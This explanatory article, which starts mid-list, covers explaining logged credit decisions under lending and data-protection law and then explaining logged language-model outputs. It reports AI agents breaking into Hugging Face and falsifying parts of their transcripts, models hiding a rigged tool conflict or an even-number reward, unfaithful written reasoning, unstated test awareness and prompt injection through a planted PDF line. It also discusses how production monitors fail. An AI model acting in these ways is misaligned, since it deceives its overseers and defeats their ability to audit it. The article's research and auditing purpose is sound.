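2. It discards the features that helped the applicant.
3. It adds together features that describe the same thing, such as several measures of card debt, and gives each group a plain label.
4. It ranks the groups and reports the top few.

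The choice of comparison group matters here as well. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of selecting reasons, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or below all applicants. Both have a counterpart in the loan model:

| Comparison group | Income | Payment record | Reasons in the letter |
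|---|---:|---:|---|
| Past applicants who scored exactly 60 | −20 | 0 | Income |
| All 100 past applicants | −22 | −13 | Income and payment record |

A lender could defend either letter under the commentary. The applicant would learn about the missed payment from only one letter, and in the March model a missed payment was no obstacle to someone with a stable income. The commentary was written for scorecards in which each factor adds its own points, and it gives no guidance on a bonus that depends on two factors together.

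#### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding one's own model is no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

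In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) concluded that a lender using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms when none of those reasons accurately described why the lender had refused the applicant.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which still requires reasons that are specific and that describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that ticks an inaccurate box therefore still risks breaking the regulation. But lenders no longer have a clear statement from the regulator about how the rule applies to explainers, and applicants cannot quote one.

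### How long to keep a request

The lender has to keep the March application to replay it, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the lender has to choose one and justify it. In *Hamburg SA conducts sector-wide investigation on credit collection services*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports a €900,000 fine in October 2024 for breaches of the duty to delete data.

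Other rules set minimum periods for keeping records. Once the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That would barely be long enough for the refused applicant, who was turned down in March and asked for an explanation in September. Regulation B generally requires American lenders to keep an application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result.

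A European lender can make a reasonable case for keeping a request for as long as the applicant could still bring a claim over the decision. The case is weaker for keeping every request indefinitely in case someone asks. The items needed for a replay also differ in how much they reveal about people:

- The logged features and score are the applicant's personal data. The lender should delete them when the chosen period ends.
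- A stored explanation is personal data too, since it describes one applicant's finances. Keeping it in place of the features does not avoid the rules.
- The model file usually contains no individual records, so the lender can often keep it for longer. Some kinds of model do store training cases, and the lender should check for this.
- The background data are the most awkward item, because they may consist of other applicants' records.

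A lender that stores 100 past applicants' details to explain one person's refusal is holding their data for someone else's benefit. If it deletes the data, it can no longer reproduce the attributions exactly. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP doesn't need stored applicant data. The lender could also use a fixed set of invented applicants, which it can keep indefinitely, though the attributions then have a slightly different meaning. Counterfactuals are the easiest to reproduce, because the lender can confirm one with only the model and the applicant's own request.

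### Can an outsider check the explanation?

CK found out that something was wrong because D&B told her she had an excellent score, which did not fit the refusal. If D&B had shown her a low score and plausible reasons, she would have had nothing to object to, even if the reasons were false.

This difficulty is a general one. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, proved that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote service cannot verify it. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away for a forbidden reason and blames the guest's shoes. Applied to a loan, the argument runs as follows:

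1. The lender's real model refuses the applicant because of a forbidden feature, such as sex.
2. The lender invents a second model that ignores sex and also refuses this applicant, for instance because of their income.
3. It sends the applicant a perfectly accurate explanation of the invented model.
4. The applicant has only their own data, the refusal and the explanation. An honest lender that really used the invented model would have sent exactly the same things, so no test on them can tell the two lenders apart.

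The proof applies to any kind of explanation, including SHAP lists, anchors and counterfactuals. Researchers have also shown that people who control a model or an explainer can deliberately make explanations misleading.

Applicants have a better chance of detecting a false explanation if they compare their cases. If two applicants' data differ only in sex and the lender refuses only one of them, the lender can't truthfully cite income as the reason. But such pairs are rare. Suppose a model uses ten independent, evenly split yes-or-no features, one of which is forbidden. Only about one in 1,024 random pairs of applicants would differ in the forbidden feature alone. Le Merrer and Trédan likewise found that looking for contradictions between explanations is unlikely to expose a dishonest service in practice.

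An applicant could also test a counterfactual by making the suggested change and applying again. This takes months, and a second refusal proves little if the lender has retrained its model in the meantime.

#### Inspection by a court or regulator

The procedure that the CJEU prescribed for trade secrets could avoid the need for the proof, because an authority can obtain information that the applicant can't. With the model and the request log, the authority's expert could rerun the disputed request and look for similar applicants whom the lender treated differently. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would have served the same purpose.

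Inspection happens only if someone complains or the authority decides to investigate, and an applicant who was given a plausible false explanation has little reason to complain. The authority also has to trust that the model it receives is the one the lender used. A dishonest lender could hand over an invented model that reproduces the disputed refusal.

#### Committing to a model version

The lender can remove some of this doubt by committing to its model in advance. In March it computes a hash of the model file combined with a secret random number, so that the hash reveals nothing useful about the model, and publishes the hash or deposits it with the regulator. In September the lender gives the inspector the file and the random number, and the inspector recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the file is the same one the lender used in March to compute the hash.

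A commitment is easy to make, but it doesn't prove that the lender used the committed model for its decisions. The inspector can test this by rerunning a random sample of logged requests on the committed model, preferably ones whose outcomes the applicants can confirm from their own letters. A lender could easily invent a model that matches one refusal, but it would be much harder to invent one that matches thousands of decisions without using the forbidden feature or a close substitute.

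#### Cryptographic proofs

With a commitment alone, the applicant still depends on an inspector who is allowed to see the model. A zero-knowledge proof removes that dependence. This cryptographic method lets one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret values it used. Researchers had already used such proofs to verify models' predictions, training and accuracy.

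*ExpProof* (2025) extends the idea to explanations, for cases where the company and the applicant have opposing interests. The company first commits to its model. When it sends someone an explanation, it attaches a proof that the explanation was correctly computed from the committed model. The recipient can check the proof without seeing the model, so the company can't base the explanation on a model other than the one it used to decide.

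This requires extra computation, because the company has to prove the steps of the calculation as well as carry them out. LIME requires a lot of it because it needs so many queries. *ExpProof* therefore presents versions of LIME that take less computation to prove, and demonstrates them on neural networks and random forests.

A valid proof shows that the company ran LIME correctly, but it can't show that LIME described the model well, and in the tests on models with known logic it often didn't. The proof also can't show that the applicant's data were accurate or that a loan officer followed the score.

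It might be better to prove a counterfactual. The lender would need to prove only two of the committed model's predictions, one for the original request and one for the altered request, and existing methods for verifying predictions are designed for that kind of task. The applicant would then know that a stable income would have changed the score from 40 to 60, but not whether the lender had left out a more helpful counterfactual, such as one that changed only their sex.

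## Explaining logged requests to large language models

Suppose the lender also uses a large language model, a neural network that generates text, to read each applicant's documents and write a short assessment for the loan officer. In March the model wrote about one applicant, "Income is irregular. I recommend refusal." In September that applicant asks what led to the recommendation.

There is no score to divide among features. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and that token joins the input for the next step. The closest thing to a score is the probability of the whole logged response:

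P(response) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The input is also much longer than a loan form. The applicant may have supplied two pages, but the model could have received thousands of tokens, including hidden instructions from the lender, retrieved passages of lending policy, and the result of a credit bureau lookup. Any of this text could account for the recommendation, and the applicant has probably seen little of it.

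### What the log has to hold

A loan model's log needs the features and the model version. For a language model, the lender should store more:

| What to log | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The full text the model received, in order, with hidden instructions and earlier messages | One changed sentence in the instructions can change the answer |
| Retrieved documents as text instead of links | The policy page may have changed since March |
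| Every tool call and its result | A new credit lookup would return September's data |
| Every token the model generated, including any written reasoning | Some explainers measure how likely these exact tokens were |
| The model version, sampling settings and random seed | They determine which tokens the software could pick |
| The processor type and software versions | They can change how the computer rounds numbers |

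If the model can act, for example by sending emails, the replay must supply the stored tool results and block new actions. But if someone alters the prompt, the model may try to make a lookup it didn't make in the original run, and the log will have no result for it.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) dealt with this by simulation in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They picked a point in a long interaction, changed something there, and reran the model from that point to the end while another language model played the user and the tools. A lender could do the same, but the answer would depend partly on how realistic the simulation was.

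A detailed log is also much less useful without the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not test whether a different instruction would have changed their behaviour. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so a log of an agent's work should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

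### Why the same prompt gives different text

Most language models choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often doesn't give the same text every time, although it should, because the software always picks the most likely token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up the additions. The applicant's assessment can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks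 first, and all the later text builds on that token.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

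The proposed fix is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the server was slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

To reproduce the March text exactly, the lender would have needed the fix in March as well. If it adds the fix only in September, every replay will give the same text, but that text may differ from the one in the log. The processor and software versions would also have to match those used in March, because the fix doesn't remove differences in output between processors or between software versions.

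For most explanations, the lender can avoid this expense by treating the answer as one draw from a range of possible answers. It could rerun the March prompt 100 times and count how many answers recommend refusal. If 60 did, the applicant could reasonably complain that the decision could easily have gone the other way, whatever reasons the text gave.

Testing a change to the prompt takes repeated runs too. Suppose the model recommends refusal 60% of the time whether or not the prompt includes a certain bank statement. An employee who runs each version once will see different recommendations 48% of the time and may conclude that the statement mattered. Even with 100 runs of each version, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

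### Removing parts of the prompt

An explainer can avoid this sampling noise by keeping the logged answer fixed and measuring how its probability changes as parts of the prompt disappear. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that works much like LIME:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, giving each sentence an even chance of staying.
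3. Run the model on what remains and read off the probability of the logged statement, without generating new text.
4. Convert the probability p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat with other selections, then fit a linear formula that predicts the log odds from which sentences were present.

The coefficients are the attributions. Suppose two sentences in the applicant's documents affect the statement "Income is irregular". One shows a month without salary, and the other mentions a contract that ends in April.

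| Sentences left in the prompt | Probability of the statement | Odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 0.90 | 9 to 1 |
| Missing salary only | 0.75 | 3 to 1 |
| Ending contract only | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 1 to 3 |

The missing salary multiplies the odds by nine and the ending contract multiplies them by three, whether or not the other is present. The attributions are the natural logarithms of these factors, 2.2 and 1.1. A linear formula fits this case perfectly in log odds but not in probabilities. Removing the sentences separately lowers the probability by 0.40 and 0.15, but removing both lowers it by 0.65, not the 0.55 that a linear formula would give.

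Removing sentences one at a time would be simpler, but it needs a run for every sentence and fails when documents repeat each other. If a payslip and a bank statement both show the missing salary, the probability of the generated statement might stay at 0.90 when either document is removed and fall to 0.10 only when both are. One-at-a-time removal would then give each document an attribution of zero. A linear fit to the log-odds for all four combinations gives each 2.2, so the employee at least learns that the salary gap mattered.

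#### How well removal works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences in the context usually matter for any one statement. They therefore fitted the formula with lasso, which keeps the number of terms small, and needed few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An answer that drew a little on many passages would probably need more runs.

ContextCite was tested on up to 1,000 cases from each of three datasets, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It was compared with other methods in a deletion test, which measured how far the log-probability of the logged statement fell when sentences were removed. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives. The test favours ContextCite, which also works by removing sentences, but it is still relevant to someone who wants to know which documents the answer depended on.

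ContextCite was especially good at finding planted instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant could hide a line in a PDF telling the model to recommend approval. When such an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An auditor investigating a suspicious approval in the log would therefore have a good chance of finding the cause.

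An ordinary citation may not identify the cause of a model's statement, because many systems prompt or train the model to cite passages that support what it writes. If the model misread a transfer between the applicant's own accounts as a missed payment, no passage would support its statement that a payment was missed. Removing sentences from the logged request and replaying it would point to the transfer.

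Two features of the method could mislead the employee. It removes about half of the sentences in each run, so the attributions describe how the model behaves on heavily cut prompts, which may differ from its behaviour on prompts close to the original. It also holds earlier parts of the response fixed when it explains a later one. Given "Income is irregular", the model may well recommend refusal even without the bank statements, so the method would attribute little of the recommendation to them. The employee should explain the whole response as well as its last sentence. The same problem arises when the model writes pages of reasoning before it answers.

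The method also needs an endpoint that returns the probability of text the caller supplies. If the lender's supplier does not offer one, the lender has to use repeated runs.

### Gradients and attention

An explainer with access to the model's internals can attribute a logged statement to tokens without removing any text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The explainer computes the gradient of the statement's log-probability with respect to each of these numbers, then sums the gradients' absolute values over all the tokens in a sentence.

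A single backward pass covers the whole prompt, so this takes much less computation than dozens of runs. But adding absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so a sentence that made refusal less likely could rank as high as one that made it more likely. The gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, which usually doesn't correspond to any actual change in wording.

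Cohen-Wang and colleagues included this method in their comparison, and ContextCite matched or beat it throughout. They also tried attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each earlier token. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. A lender therefore can't assume that they will be informative for its model just because they were for another.

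### Translating internal activity into text

Prompt attribution can show that a bank statement affected the response, but not what information the model drew from it. To find that out, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token. The log doesn't have to contain them, because anyone with the model can run the logged prompt and response through it again and recover the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

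In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe a way to translate activations into English. It uses two modified copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
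3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction, and teaches the second to reconstruct more accurately.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Training both copies on summaries of text first brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still miss a fifth to two-fifths of the variation. A description can also score well without being true, as long as the second copy can use it.

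In one test that resembles a disputed request, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how internal features contributed to a particular output. The graph showed a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool call and outweighed a feature for the tool's result. The two methods agreed, which makes the account fairly convincing, though both examine the same internal activity.

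In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model produced any, so the team suspected that faulty training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They then found such examples in the training data. The evidence in this case is stronger because it came from outside the model's internals.

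#### False details in the translations

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about a Korean dynasty, one description named a historical source that was not in the text. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

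An employee can check a claim about the prompt against the logged prompt, but there is no similar record for checking claims about what the model was computing, which investigators care about most. One partial test is to edit the description, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activation. The researchers tried this with the description of a half-written poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making matching edits. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

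The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions reveal. In a test on a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective, descriptions from a layer near the middle revealed the objective, but those from a later layer did not. Failing to find something at one layer is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the model.

These methods require access to the model's internals. Anthropic has released the training code and trained translators for several open models, so a lender that runs one of those models could try the methods itself. A lender that rents a closed model has to rely on its supplier to apply them.

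### The model's own account of its reasons

The employee could give the model the March log and ask why it recommended refusal. The model would probably give a fluent answer, but it would be reading the transcript afresh, as another person or model might, and could cite reasons that played no part in the original recommendation.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which leaves an account from the time of the decision. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested such accounts by adding hints to questions and checking whether the written reasoning mentioned a hint when it had changed the model's answer. The reasoning often left the hint out. A lender that reads the March reasoning may therefore find a sensible argument about income and no mention of the sentence that changed the result.

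An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows the same gap in a newer model. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number without further instructions, it always gave one. When hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the text descriptions translated from its activations. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and fed the change back into the model, it gave odd numbers more often.

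#### Predicting the effect of a change

Zeng and colleagues tested whether models can correctly report what would change their answers. They ran each model several times on an original prompt and an altered one, recorded whether the most common answer changed, and separately asked the model whether its answer would change.

Even strong models failed to predict their own answers in easy cases. On one school-level arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the right answer, 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the addition would change their answers, both models said it wouldn't. If the lender's model behaved like this, it could report that a misleading line in a document had no effect on its assessment even when the line had changed the result.

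Models also predicted their own behavior inaccurately. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that it would use certain built-in functions in a programming task, but it used them in only one of five attempts.

High accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If only 5% of alterations change a model's answer, the model will be right 95% of the time by always replying "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular case. Current models did better than the rule but were far from reliable, and more capable models did not consistently score higher.

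Training three open models on examples of their own behaviour improved their overall scores, but this did not show that they had gained special access to their own workings. When the researchers trained Llama and Qwen models to predict how often a change would alter an answer, Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Another pair of models did have an advantage in predicting themselves, so the evidence is mixed. Still, the lender has little reason to prefer the March model's own explanation to another capable model's explanation based on the same log.

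The employee can still use such an account to decide what to test. If the model attributes its recommendation to irregular income, the employee can remove the sentences about income and see whether the recommendation becomes less likely. Zeng and colleagues likewise advise checking a model's reports against its behaviour before acting on them.

### Use in production

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A log of such a model's text would omit more of what led to the answer.

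This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has moved away from trying to explain them completely. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including investigations of unwanted behaviour such as recent cyberattacks by AI systems. These investigations resemble replaying a logged request because the team often tries to identify which parts of the context drove a decision. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

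Anthropic already bases production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In earlier tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the translators to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned being tested. But the translators also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the translator had picked up the topic. If a monitor flagged the same share, 4%, of a million daily requests, someone would have to review 40,000 requests a day.

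The monitor could also miss signs. On one evaluation, it detected fewer than the model's own text contained, apparently because the researchers had translated only 50 tokens from each long response. Someone investigating a single logged request can translate every token, compare several layers and test each suggestion by changing the prompt. In such an investigation, a false detail wastes some time, whereas in a live monitor it could block a legitimate request.
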